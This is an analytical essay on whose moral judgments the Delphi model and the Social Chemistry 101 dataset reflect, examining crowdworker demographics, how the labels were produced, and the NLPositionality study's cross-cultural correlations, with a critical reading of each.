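# Whose moral judgments Delphi and Social Chemistry match: the demographic evidence and the claim to commonsense morality

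## Delphi, Social Chemistry and the people who labelled them

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an everyday situation and returns a moral verdict on it. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021 with a public demo that drew more than four million queries. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented it as a system for commonsense moral reasoning. Most of Delphi's training examples come from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset in which crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) attached rules of conduct and moral labels to everyday situations.

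Delphi's published answer on mowing the lawn late at night when the neighbours are in town is "it's rude". Many people would probably agree, at least where people have lawns and neighbours within earshot. Clearly fewer would agree with its answer that eating with the left hand is normal in India or Sri Lanka, where people commonly regard this as unclean and offensive. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues list this answer among the model's failures in their 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

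A dataset's or model's demographic alignment with a group of people is how closely its labels or outputs agree with that group's judgments. (The word "alignment" here means statistical agreement, not AI safety.) Researchers can measure it directly by asking many people to judge the same situations and comparing the answers. They can also find out who supplied the original judgments and guess from that. The second kind of evidence is older and easier to get, but understanding it requires knowing how the data was produced.

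### How workers wrote and labelled the rules

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) began *Social Chemistry 101* with about 104,000 one-line situations from four sources. They took 32,000 post titles from r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit to things, and 30,000 from r/amitheasshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask other users who was in the wrong. The rest were 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about daily life, and 12,000 headlines from the archive of the American advice column Dear Abby.

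The researchers kept only the titles of the Reddit posts, so a worker saw "banning my ex from my Spotify account" and none of the story behind it. They also left out the votes by which the r/amitheasshole community decides who was in the right. Many of the situations in Social Chemistry therefore came from Reddit users, but the judgments did not come from their votes.

The answers came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. A rule of thumb combines a judgment with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." The instructions were to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, to make each rule understandable without the situation and general enough to apply elsewhere, and to avoid repeating an idea or merely reversing it. Workers could skip situations they found unclear,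 sexual or disturbing. They wrote 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each, of which about 260,000 were unique.

The rules did not have to agree with one another. For a post about uninviting a friend from a wedding, one rule is that it is reasonable to withdraw the invitation once the friendship is over, and another is that doing so is tacky. Forbes and colleagues wanted this disagreement because they were describing norms, as descriptive ethics does, and they treated conflicts between rules as the source of moral dilemmas.

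Next, a worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, broke it down. For the blender rule, the worker would write out the action (running the blender at 5am) and the judgment (it's rude), then fill in a set of attributes, such as whether the action is legal where the worker lives, how much cultural pressure the worker feels about it, and which broad moral concern it touches. The two attributes that matter most here are the social judgment, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", and anticipated agreement, the share of people who would probably agree with the rule, in five bins from under 1% to over 90%. Workers completed about 365,000 of these breakdowns.

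According to the appendix, Forbes and colleagues asked labellers to record the social judgment already contained in the rule, not to give their own. A labeller who saw nothing wrong with running a blender early in the morning still had to mark it as bad, because the rule calls it rude, and could show disagreement only by giving a low estimate of how many people would agree with the rule. This was a sensible way to record controversial opinions faithfully, but it means that the moral content of a label comes from whoever wrote the rule rather than from the labeller.

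### From Social Chemistry to Delphi

Delphi's training data goes by the name Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues describe it as 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers, and they assembled it from existing datasets:

| Source | Items in the Norm Bank | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1.5 million | Actions, situations and rules of thumb with their judgments |
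| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions inside short structured narratives |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, with labels for offensive or lewd implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, deliberately unambiguous scenarios |

Social Chemistry thus accounts for nearly nine items in ten. The researchers used templates to turn its 292,000 rules into 1.5 million training items, about five per rule on average, so the items don't represent 1.5 million separate judgments. They presented an action alone, the action with its situation, or either one rephrased as a question. They also varied punctuation, inflection and capitalization so that the model would cope with untidy input.

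To make the yes-or-no items, the researchers took a rule of thumb, such as one that calls it kind to protect other people's feelings, and used semi-automatic heuristics to produce its opposite, which calls the same thing rude. Delphi then had to learn to answer "yes, it is kind" to the original and "no, it is kind" to the reversed version. The researchers made 478,000 statements in this way. They describe each statement's label as showing whether general society agrees or disagrees with it, but the label comes from a rule that one worker wrote and reflects that person's opinion.

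Social Chemistry records the anticipated agreement with each rule, which could have been used to separate contested rules from widely held ones. Jiang and colleagues list the fields they took from the dataset as the action, the situation, the social judgment and the wording of the judgment, but not anticipated agreement. Unless they used it in some other way, Delphi was trained on rules that half the public would reject in the same form as rules that nearly everyone holds.

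Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on a great deal of web text. Further training on question sets about how the world works turned T5 into UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank to answer each query with a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a phrase. The phrases for Social Chemistry items are the rule writers' own, so when Delphi answers "it's rude", it is using wording it learned from crowdworkers who had called various things rude.

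It is hard to say how much of Delphi's moral outlook comes from those workers and how much from the earlier text. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than two thousand, the model reached 86.9% accuracy, against 93.2% with all of them. Either the web text had prepared it to give most of the expected answers, or a few broad regularities are enough to pass most of the test. In either case, the labellers cannot be the only source of whatever skew Delphi has, and nobody has a demographic record of the people who wrote the web text T5 was trained on.

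The demo later switched to an improved version, Delphi+. To make it, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities. They showed Delphi's answer to each query to at least three workers and asked them to correct it if they found it wrong. These workers were a further group of judges, and the public demo's users had chosen the topics they judged.

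### What the 92.8% measures

In the best-known result about Delphi, Jiang and colleagues report that its predictions match crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. In 2021, they wrote of "the correct judgment" rather than a match. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, scored 60.2% without worked examples and 82.8% with them.

The article's two descriptions of this test are not quite consistent. The introduction describes it as a comparison with stored labels. The results section reports the same 92.8% for a test on 1,000 examples in which human raters evaluated the answers. According to the methods section, three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The second description is more specific and probably right.

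The difference matters a little because it is easier to find an answer plausible than to come up with it independently. Someone who would have said "it's fine" about the late lawnmower may well accept "it's rude" as something a reasonable person could say. However, the 93.2% from the experiment on training-set size is nearly the same, and it seems to come from an automatic comparison with the stored labels. The automatic scoring is also lenient. Its two-way version merges "good" with "discretionary", and it counts a phrase as correct if it matches the label in being positive or negative, so "rude" and "disgusting" would score the same.

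Delphi's 92.8% score measures how closely it reproduces the judgments of its own crowd. The questions and the answer key both come from the Norm Bank, and the human raters came from the same online labour market as the people who wrote Social Chemistry's rules. Jiang and colleagues collected no demographic information about these raters because their study was not meant to compare groups. If 137 retired judges in Osaka had written the rules, a model could in principle have scored 92.8% against them while giving different verdicts. Likewise, a lower score for another model means that its judgments differ more from this crowd's, which may or may not be a defect.

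So the 92.8% is good evidence that Delphi mostly reproduces the judgments the crowd put into the data. To find out who agrees with Delphi, we still need to know who was in the crowd.

### The workers on record

The 137 in the example above is the actual number of people who worked on Social Chemistry. Forbes and colleagues admitted workers only after a paid qualification round, which included a quiz on the guidelines, and a trial period in which the researchers read every rule the workers wrote. They then spot-checked each batch and sent feedback to the whole group. The process tested whether workers could follow instructions, not what they believed, but it left a group so small that each member would have had to write over two thousand rules on average.

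There are two published demographic counts of the workers who labelled Social Chemistry. Forbes and colleagues describe all 137 workers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the 100 who labelled a subset of 400 rules. The public release contains no individual records, so Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues obtained them from the dataset's creators.

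| | All workers, in % (Forbes and colleagues) | Workers on the 400 rules, out of 100 (Galarnyk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55 women, 45 men | 56 women, 44 men |
| Race | 89 white, 7 Black | 83 white only, 10 white and another group, 3 Hispanic, 2 Black, 2 Asian |
| Age | 27 aged 21–29, 39 aged 30–39, 19 aged 40–49 | 26 aged 18–29, 38 aged 30–39, 25 aged 40–49, 11 aged 50–69 |
| Education | 44 with a bachelor's degree, 36 with some college or an associate's degree | 62 "bachelor", 38 "non bachelor" |
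| Class | 47 middle, 41 working | 48 middle or upper-middle, 43 working, 9 lower |
| Children | 63 none | 64 none |
| Country | 94 with ten or more years in the US | all US residents |

The two columns agree well, as they should if the hundred are among the 137. The education figures differ, presumably because Galarnyk and colleagues counted people with higher degrees as bachelor's holders too. Only about 60 of the 137 (44%) are listed as holding a bachelor's degree, which is too few to supply the 62 in the hundred.

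Country and race stand out. All the workers lived in the United States, nearly all for a decade or more, and roughly nine in ten were white. About two thirds were under 40, and in the smaller group nobody was over 69. Most had at least some college education, and there were slightly more women than men. These percentages are shares of workers, not of rules. If a few people wrote a large share of the rules, as often happens on such platforms, the demographic mix behind the data could differ from the mix in the table.

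Social Chemistry's workers roughly fit the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), which behavioural scientists coined to criticise research on "people" for mostly studying a narrow and unusual set of societies. The workers lived in the United States, which makes them Western, Industrialized and Democratic, and the education figures support calling them fairly well educated. They also leaned young. They were rich only by world standards and were not an American elite. Half of the hundred workers on the 400 rules reported incomes under $50,000, and about half described themselves as working or lower class.

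Less is known about who labelled the other three datasets. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to these workers, so they collected any demographic details the original publications reported. They describe the Norm Bank as the work of "educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and call this a limited slice of the population. That description is based largely on Social Chemistry, which is reasonable given its share of the data. Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS together supply about 193,000 of the 1.7 million items. Even if entirely different people, spread evenly across the world, had labelled them, close to 90% of the training data would still come from the same 137 workers in the United States. The three datasets could have more influence on particular topics than their share suggests, especially Social Bias Frames, which the researchers included specifically to counter prejudice.

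### Where a population gets in

Labellers get most of the attention in discussions of bias in datasets, but people shaped this one at other points as well.

The people who wrote the situations determined what there was to judge. They were Reddit users, readers who wrote to an advice columnist, and the crowdworkers behind ROCStories, and neither demographic count includes them. Their situations involve ex-partners on shared music accounts, difficult wedding guests, roommates and household chores. A dataset built from the worries of farmers in Punjab or of a monastery would cover other subjects, and would leave out music accounts as completely as Social Chemistry leaves out, say, the duties of a younger brother's wife. This skew does not make any single verdict wrong, but it shows up when a user asks about something the situations don't cover and the model has to extend a rule from other situations.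 The left-handed meal may be an example.

For the labels, the relevant population is the 137 workers, or more exactly those who wrote the rules, because the labellers were told to copy the rule's verdict. The writers also chose which norm to apply to each situation. Someone who reads about punching a friend who stole can write that one should not injure people, that one should not steal, or that it is all right to want revenge. Forbes and colleagues give all three as examples, but a different group might have thought first of a rule about family honour or about going to an elder.

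Most rules in Social Chemistry had a single labeller, as Galarnyk and colleagues point out, so there was nothing to average or put to a vote. But the 400 special rules had 50 labellers each, which makes it possible to measure how far the workers agreed. Galarnyk and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the question of how many people would agree with a rule, alpha was −0.032.

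That figure is surprisingly low for such a homogeneous group, but the question asks workers to estimate public opinion rather than judge the act, and people can share a moral view without knowing how common it is. Alpha also comes out low when most of the ratings fall into one or two of the available bins, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. Still, the figure suggests that the 137 people did not all think alike, since their estimates differed despite their similar backgrounds. Delphi nevertheless returns one verdict per query. Where the rules in its training data conflict, training favours whichever answer the examples make most probable, and the user never learns that there was another.

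### What the records leave open

A demographic record shows who the researchers asked, but not whether other people would have answered differently. Suppose all 137 workers thought it was bad to help a friend spread fake news. If people in Lagos, Lima and Seoul agree, the workers' race and country made no difference to that label, and Delphi's answer has wide support even though it came from a narrow group. If they disagree, the label is seriously skewed, but the demographic record would be the same in both cases.

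Forbes and colleagues did look for differences inside their own pool. Using the 400 rules with 50 labellers each, they ran regressions of the labels on the workers' traits. Women, people in urban areas, people in larger households, the better educated, and workers in states that vote Democratic all tended to expect more public agreement with the judgment of an action. The coefficients are small, 0.104 for being a woman and 0.085 for urban living, and both are well clear of the threshold for statistical significance. Age made no significant difference to any of the labels in their table. (Their text does say that younger workers and women picked more favourable social judgments, but the table marks both effects as not significant.)

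Only education had a detectable effect on the social judgment itself, at 0.025. The labellers, however, were transcribing judgments, not giving their own. If fifty people copy the word "rude" onto a scale, their age and sex should not matter much. The instructions would produce roughly this result whatever the labellers' own opinions, so the near-absence of an effect is not evidence of moral consensus. The regression also covered residents of only one country, so it cannot show how people elsewhere would judge.

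To find out whose moral judgments the labels match, researchers have to ask new people to judge the same items and compare their answers with the existing labels. This is called re-annotation. The NLPositionality study of 2023 did this for both Social Chemistry and Delphi. Jiang and colleagues cite it when they concede that Delphi's judgments match those of people from non-English-speaking countries less well.

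## What volunteers from 87 countries showed in the NLPositionality study

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers from many countries to judge 300 of Social Chemistry's items, then compared their answers with the dataset's labels and Delphi's output.

The study's name combines NLP (natural language processing, or computing with human language) with positionality, the social science term for how a person's identity and experience shape their outlook. Santy and colleagues extend the term to datasets and models. They also distinguish two problems that people often call bias. One is prejudice picked up from society, as when software associates men with doctors and women with nurses. The other is software working worse for some users than for others, as when captioning software fails to understand women's voices. They study the second problem, asking for whom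 Social Chemistry and Delphi work well as guides to what people think is right and wrong.

Three of the study's five authors had helped make the model or the dataset they were testing. Ronan Le Bras and Jenny Liang co-wrote the 2021 Delphi paper, and Maarten Sap co-wrote Social Chemistry. This gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate the skew they report. Santy and colleagues published the study at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2023 conference, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award.

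### Who rated what

The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in online experiments without pay. The researchers advertised theirs as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" and opened it in April 2022. By late May 2023, 612 people had given 11,294 ratings. (The 87 countries are the total for the whole study, including a second half in which 484 other volunteers rated possible hate speech.)

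The experiment asked each volunteer to rate 25 items, but volunteers averaged about 18 ratings each, so many must have stopped early or skipped some. In return, the site showed them the AI's answer and the answers of other people from their country after each rating, and at the end it gave them a percentage of agreement with the AI. Santy and colleagues argue that curiosity produces better data than payment does. Most of the research they cite for this is by Katharina Reinecke, one of the paper's co-authors.

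Volunteers could not change a rating after seeing how the AI and others from their country had rated the same item, but this feedback might well have influenced their ratings of later items. It probably led to somewhat more agreement within countries, and with the AI, than the same people would have shown without it.

The volunteers were more varied than the original workers but by no means a cross-section of humanity, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge. They needed internet access and an interest in quizzes about AI. More than 70% of the ratings came from people who had lived longest in an English-speaking country. Of the ratings with a recorded age, 78% came from people under 30, some of them minors. (The ratings listed by country add up to 11,551, slightly more than the total in the text. Perhaps the researchers made the two counts at different times.)

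The researchers took the 300 items from rules that Social Chemistry's labellers had expected about half the public to agree with, which affects how high any correlation could be. They balanced the items across broad moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Each item stated only an action, such as "Going to church to practice your religion", and volunteers chose one of five answers from "It's very bad" to "It's very good".

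Santy and colleagues describe this setup as identical to the original one, but the original labellers recorded the judgment stated in a rule, whereas the volunteers were asked to give their own view "from an ethical perspective". This difference helps show whose morality the dataset matches, because the study compares the volunteers' opinions with those of the people who wrote the rules.

The volunteers also had less context than the rule writers, who worked from a situation such as the title of a Reddit post. A volunteer who read only "Telling a woman what to do" had to imagine whether the speaker was a controlling husband, a manager or a driving instructor. People from different places may imagine different situations, so some apparent moral disagreement could be disagreement about what is happening.

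### The groups

Volunteers had to say only which country they had lived in longest and whether they had taken the test before. All other background questions, including those on age, education, gender, religion and native language, were optional. The site asked about ethnicity only in the United States, so the "White" row in the results describes only white people there.

Following the World Values Survey, the researchers grouped countries into nine cultural spheres, which are clusters of countries with similar values. They preferred spheres to continents because Asia would put Japan together with Saudi Arabia. Some of the groupings are still odd. "West-South-Asia" contains India, Israel and Vietnam, and the Latin American sphere contains the Philippines. The African-Islamic sphere includes Albania, Nigeria and Indonesia. It has about 20 countries in the study but only 316 moral ratings,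 which is about 17 people at 18 ratings each.

The paper describes these groups as people who "grow up" in a sphere, but volunteers were not asked where they grew up. Someone who left Mexico at 15 and then lived in Texas for 30 years counts as English-speaking. The study also reports results by current country of residence, and the two sets of results sometimes differ.

### From one item to a correlation

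"Telling a woman what to do" is one of the items on which the volunteers disagreed, and it is a convenient one for following the calculation. The five answers appear to run from −2 for "very bad" to 2 for "very good", with "okay" at 0. Men's ratings averaged −0.38, which rounds to "okay". Women's averaged −1.33, which rounds to "bad". Non-binary volunteers averaged −0.33, close to the men, but their ratings had a variance of 4.33, against 0.55 for men and 0.27 for women. (Variance measures how far ratings spread around their average.)

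Santy and colleagues do not list the individual ratings, but some can be worked out from the averages and variances. The non-binary respondents' ratings have an average of −0.33 and a variance of 4.33. Only one set of answers on this scale produces those figures: one "very bad", one "bad" and one "very good". The average therefore comes from just three people. The women's figures fit six people, four answering "bad" and two "very bad", and the men's figures fit eight people.

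Each group's average then becomes half of a pair, and the dataset's label for the same item is the other half. Suppose Social Chemistry has the action down as "bad", or −1. The women's pair would be (−1.33, −1) and the men's (−0.38, −1). Doing this for every item a group rated gives up to 300 pairs, and Pearson's r measures how closely the two columns of numbers rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

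Here $x_i$ is the group's average rating of item $i$, $y_i$ is the dataset's label for it, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all items. An r of 1 means that the ratings and labels rise together in an exact straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that a linear relationship with the other accounts for, which is about 58% for an r of 0.76 and about 20% for an r of 0.45.

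Because the formula subtracts each column's average, it ignores how harsh a group is overall. If women had rated every item one step lower than the dataset does, their correlation would still be 1. "Matching" in this study therefore means ranking and spacing the actions similarly, even if the verdicts differ. Men and women have almost the same correlation with Social Chemistry, 0.73 and 0.74, despite being nearly a full step apart on telling a woman what to do, because one item in 300 barely changes r, even if it may matter a lot to the people concerned.

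Averaging within a group hides disagreement too. The three non-binary volunteers who gave three different answers are counted as a single, fairly neutral −0.33. Santy and colleagues list this as a limitation and advise other researchers not to average labels this way when building models.

The Social Chemistry side of the comparison is a little less clear. Santy and colleagues say that the dataset has multiple labels for each item and that they averaged them. But most rules had only one labeller, so the "average" for those rules is one worker's record of one writer's opinion.

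For Delphi, the researchers used the model's output probabilities in place of labels. They do not explain how they turned the probabilities of "good", "discretionary" and "bad" into one number. However they did it, a volunteer who answers "very bad" is rating how bad an act is, and a probability doesn't quite measure that. If Delphi gives "bad" a probability of 99% for littering and 80% for betraying a friend, the first classification is more certain, but this doesn't make littering the worse act. The mismatch could lower Delphi's correlations with every group without any difference in moral outlook.

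The researchers also calculated whether each correlation was statistically significant, meaning that it would rarely arise by chance if the true value were zero. Because running many such tests will produce some lucky results, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0000204, which corresponds to the 49 groups in their results. Most of the correlations for moral judgments pass this strict standard. But it only tests whether each correlation differs from zero, while most of the claims about skew are that one group's correlation is higher than another's.

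### The correlations

The table gives the correlations for every group with at least 100 ratings, from highest to lowest. A dagger marks correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Volunteers grouped by | Social Chemistry's labels | Delphi's output |
|---|---|---|
| Country lived in longest | English-speaking 0.76, Confucian 0.75, Baltic 0.73, Protestant Europe 0.65, Catholic Europe 0.64, West-South-Asia 0.63, Orthodox Europe 0.56, African-Islamic 0.54, Latin American 0.45† | Baltic 0.72, English-speaking 0.61, West-South-Asia 0.60, Catholic Europe 0.59, Confucian 0.58, Orthodox Europe 0.58, Protestant Europe 0.57, African-Islamic 0.49†, Latin American 0.41† |
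| Education | College 0.74, graduate school 0.72, high school 0.67, PhD 0.65, pre-high school 0.56, professional school 0.53 | College 0.66, PhD 0.55, graduate school 0.54, high school 0.54, pre-high school 0.46, professional school 0.46 |
| Ethnicity (US only) | White 0.73, Asian 0.66, Latino 0.62, Black 0.61, Native American 0.59 | White 0.61, Asian 0.55, Latino 0.52, Native American 0.52, Black 0.50 |
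| Gender | Women 0.74, men 0.73, non-binary 0.60 | Men 0.63, women 0.60, non-binary 0.51 |
| Native language | English 0.76, other 0.62 | English 0.64, other 0.54 |
| Age | 20–30 0.74, 10–20 0.70, 50–60 0.69, 30–40 0.66, 60–70 0.64, 40–50 0.62 | 20–30 0.66, 10–20 0.61, 40–50 0.55, 50–60 0.53, 30–40 0.52, 60–70 0.49 |
| Religion | Christian 0.73, Jewish 0.66, Hindu 0.65, Buddhist 0.64, Muslim 0.63 | Hindu 0.60, Jewish 0.60, Muslim 0.59, Buddhist 0.58, Christian 0.55 |

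Santy and colleagues summarise their results, including those on hate speech, as alignment "predominantly with Western, White, college-educated, and younger populations". The Social Chemistry results give some support to each of these adjectives. Alignment is highest with English-speaking countries among the spheres, college-educated people by education, white Americans by ethnicity, and people in their twenties by age.

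Social Chemistry and Delphi match some groups better than others, but every group in the table correlates positively with both, and most of the correlations are above 0.5. Even on items chosen for being controversial, people who had lived longest in Nigeria, Turkey or Indonesia tended to rank actions in an order similar to that of the American crowdworkers.

The rows also overlap, because they sort the same ratings in different ways. A white American college student aged 22 who speaks English at home contributes to "English-speaking", "college", "White", "English" and "20–30" all at once. If only one of these traits affected the match, the others would still score high because so many of the volunteers had them together. The researchers point out that their method does not separate such combinations. Readers can't tell from the table whether a college-educated 25-year-old in Jakarta judges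 more like other Indonesians or other graduates.

Two of the gaps look more reliable than the rest. Native English speakers' ratings have a correlation of 0.76 with Social Chemistry, compared with 0.62 for non-native speakers, who gave over 2,000 ratings. Non-binary volunteers have the lowest correlation of any gender group with both Social Chemistry and Delphi. They gave 858 ratings, more than PhD holders or people from Protestant Europe, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap very well.

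Language is a confounding variable, though, because it affects both upbringing and reading comprehension. The items were short English phrases cut from longer sentences. A volunteer in Warsaw with good but imperfect English might misread one and give an answer that seems to reflect a different moral view. Such misreadings may explain some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.62, but the study did not measure how well the volunteers understood the items.

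### What the headline leaves out

"Western" is the most doubtful of the four adjectives. Volunteers from the Confucian sphere (China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) match Social Chemistry almost as well as those from English-speaking countries do, at 0.75 and 0.76. Protestant and Catholic Europe, at 0.65 and 0.64, are about 0.1 lower and practically level with West-South-Asia. If the dataset matched the West in general, volunteers from Germany and France should match it better than those from China and Japan. "English-speaking" describes the top of the list better, although the Confucian sphere came second.

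The order also changes when the volunteers are grouped by where they live now. English-speaking countries still score 0.76 with Social Chemistry, but the Confucian sphere drops to 0.68, Catholic Europe falls to 0.53, and Latin America rises to 0.54. Orthodox Europe is now last at 0.47, just behind the African-Islamic sphere at 0.49. English-speaking countries are at the top and the African-Islamic sphere is near the bottom whichever question is used, but the rankings of the other groups depend much more on the question.

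For Delphi, a Western skew is hard to find when volunteers are grouped by the country they lived in longest. Baltic volunteers have the highest correlation (0.72, from 140 ratings). The next six spheres all fall between 0.57 and 0.61, with English-speaking countries at one end of the range and Protestant Europe at the other. Only the African-Islamic and Latin American spheres are clearly lower. When volunteers are grouped by country of residence, English-speaking countries rise to 0.65, tying with the Baltic sphere. But Catholic Europe falls from 0.59 to 0.41, the lowest of any sphere, and Latin America rises from 0.41 to 0.56. Presumably most of the Catholic Europeans are the same people under both groupings, which suggests that a few volunteers who had moved made a large difference.

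Santy and colleagues say Delphi has a pattern similar to Social Chemistry's "but to a lesser degree", and they mention the Baltic result. Their description is fair for education and ethnicity. College-educated volunteers lead professional-school graduates by 0.20 with Delphi and 0.21 with Social Chemistry, and white Americans lead Black Americans by 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. But the gap between English-speaking countries and the African-Islamic sphere falls from 0.22 with Social Chemistry to 0.12 with Delphi.

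"College-educated" is accurate if taken literally, but it does not extend to everyone with more schooling, because the correlation with Social Chemistry peaks at college. It rises from 0.56 for people who have not reached high school to 0.67 for high school and 0.74 for college, then falls to 0.72 for graduate school and 0.65 for PhD holders. People who went to professional school, such as doctors and lawyers, have the lowest correlation, 0.53. PhD holders therefore match the dataset slightly less closely than the high school group, which presumably includes many teenagers who were still in school.

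Delphi's judgments align about equally well with those of PhD holders (0.55), graduate-school volunteers and high-school volunteers (both 0.54). Alignment is lowest for professional-school graduates, tied with people who haven't reached high school. The professional-school result rests on only 460 ratings, too few for firm conclusions about that group, but it isn't evidence that the model favours the highly educated.

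Volunteers in their twenties match both the Social Chemistry dataset and the Delphi model best, and teenagers come second for both. After 30, Social Chemistry's correlations show no steady decline. They are 0.66 for people in their thirties, 0.62 for those in their forties, 0.69 for those in their fifties and 0.64 for those in their sixties, so people in their fifties apparently match the dataset about as well as teenagers do. Delphi's correlations drop more clearly at 30, from 0.61 or above in both younger groups to 0.55 or below in every older group. The evidence for a younger skew is therefore stronger for Delphi than for Social Chemistry, which supplied most of Delphi's training examples.

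The headline finding leaves out religion, perhaps because the results are awkward. Of the five religions in the table, Christians have the highest correlation with Social Chemistry, at 0.73, and the lowest with Delphi, at 0.55. Muslims have a correlation of 0.59 with Delphi. That difference is small, and Muslims gave only 319 ratings against the Christians' 1,969, so the result does not show that Delphi has a Muslim outlook. But a model with a strongly Western and Christian slant should not have matched Christians worst. The table also leaves out most of the volunteers, since the religious groups gave only about a quarter of the ratings. A "none" category appears in the researchers' examples but not among the correlations.

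One of those examples is going to church to practise one's religion. Christians gave it an average of 1.33 ("good"), Buddhists 0.00 and people without a religion 0.05 (both "okay"). No group's average made churchgoing bad, and the disagreement is over whether it deserves praise or is merely acceptable. Another item, questioning your sexual orientation, averaged 0.88 among teenagers, 0.14 among people in their twenties, and exactly 0 among people in their thirties and forties. Disagreements like these lower a correlation even though none of the groups condemns what another approves of.

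### GPT-4 on the same items

The researchers gave the same 300 items to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when they published in 2023. They asked it how socially acceptable each action was, with "good", "okay" and "bad" as the possible answers. The prompt contained no worked examples.

GPT-4 matched the volunteers better than Delphi did in most groups. Its correlation was 0.74 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.73 for Christians and 0.72 for Muslims, compared with 0.61, 0.55 and 0.59 for Delphi. This is a little surprising, since Delphi was the one trained specifically to give moral verdicts. GPT-4 may simply have been better at interpreting the phrases. The difference between probabilities and plain verdicts may also have contributed.

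Santy and colleagues report that GPT-4's correlations were highest with people who grow up or live in English-speaking countries, but their table doesn't quite support this. By country lived in longest, the Confucian sphere ties with the English-speaking one at 0.74, and by residence it is ahead, with 0.77 against 0.73. The African-Islamic and Latin American spheres are again at the bottom, both with 0.47 by country lived in longest. They also write that Black, Latino and Native American volunteers consistently come last, but GPT-4's correlation with Native Americans is 0.64, second only to its correlation with white Americans. That figure comes from just 103 ratings, however.

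### Do datasets match the people who labelled them?

Santy and colleagues attribute the skew to the labellers. They observe that Social Chemistry's workers were largely women, white, aged 30 to 39, college-educated and American, and that all of these traits "have high correlation to the dataset". They suggest that labellers make unstated assumptions, based on their own lives, about an item's context, and that these assumptions affect the labels.

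The mechanism is plausible, especially for actions as vague as telling a woman what to do. The workers who wrote the rules would naturally have pictured American husbands, bosses and wedding guests, and readers who picture the same people should tend to reach the same verdict. But the mechanism explains the results only if traits that were common among the workers go with higher correlations than other traits do. High correlations for those traits aren't enough, because most of the correlations are high.

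The idea that datasets match their annotators works least well for age. Of the 137 workers, 39% were in their thirties, the largest group, and 27% were in their twenties. If datasets matched their annotators by age, volunteers in their thirties should have the highest correlation with Social Chemistry, or close to it. Their correlation is 0.66, which ranks fourth of the six age groups in the table. It is lower than the correlation for teenagers (0.70), who were almost entirely absent from the original workforce, and for people in their fifties (0.69), of whom there were few. If 0.66 counts as a "high correlation", Social Chemistry also has a high correlation with Jewish and Hindu volunteers, at 0.66 and 0.65.

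One possible defence is that the twenty-somethings wrote more than their share of the rules. Another is that volunteers in their thirties gave far fewer ratings than teenagers did (870 against 3,360), and larger groups tend to get higher correlations because averaging more ratings removes more noise. The second defence cannot explain why people in their fifties did better, since they gave only 308 ratings. But the difference between 0.69 and 0.66 is small enough to be due to chance, in which case the safest reading is that age past 30 makes little difference.

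The other traits give the explanation mixed support. White Americans and college-educated people come first in their categories, as expected. The gender results don't help test the explanation, since the correlations for women and men differ by only 0.01 and the workers were 55% women. The top of the nationality list fits, but it's unclear why volunteers from China, Japan and Korea would match a set of American labels better than volunteers from Germany or France do. A rival explanation, based on the number of ratings, fits more of the results. In every category in the table, the group that gave the most ratings also has the highest correlation with Social Chemistry.

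If the labellers' outlook carried over to the dataset and then to Delphi, both should match the same people. They do to some extent, but the correlation drops very unevenly from dataset to model. It falls by 0.18 for Christians, 0.17 for the Confucian sphere and 0.15 for English-speaking countries, but by only 0.04 for Muslims and 0.01 for the Baltic sphere. For Orthodox Europe it rises by 0.02. Delphi seems to have lost the most agreement with some of the people its training data matched best.

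The web text used to train T5 could have pulled Delphi away from its labellers' judgments, or training on so many rules could have smoothed out individual writers' opinions on contested items. Using probabilities could also have distorted the comparison. Correlating Delphi's output directly with Social Chemistry's labels on the same 300 items would help narrow this down, but Santy and colleagues do not report that correlation. If it were very high, Delphi would have reproduced its labellers' verdicts and the uneven drop would be mostly noise. If it were closer to 0.6, the labellers' backgrounds could explain only part of whose judgments Delphi matches.

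## How far the correlations can be trusted

The largest groups of volunteers in the NLPositionality study may match Social Chemistry best because they think most like the people who produced the dataset, or only because averages of many ratings are less noisy. Santy and colleagues published enough figures to estimate roughly how much of the pattern is due to noise. The choice of items and the way volunteers took part also affect what the correlations can show.

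### Items that Americans thought controversial

The correlations cover only contested cases, because the study used only rules that the labellers expected to divide the public. That choice makes sense in a study of disagreement, since questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether murder is wrong, would reveal little. A random sample of the dataset would include actions that nearly everyone praises or condemns, so every group's correlation would probably be higher and the gaps between groups smaller.

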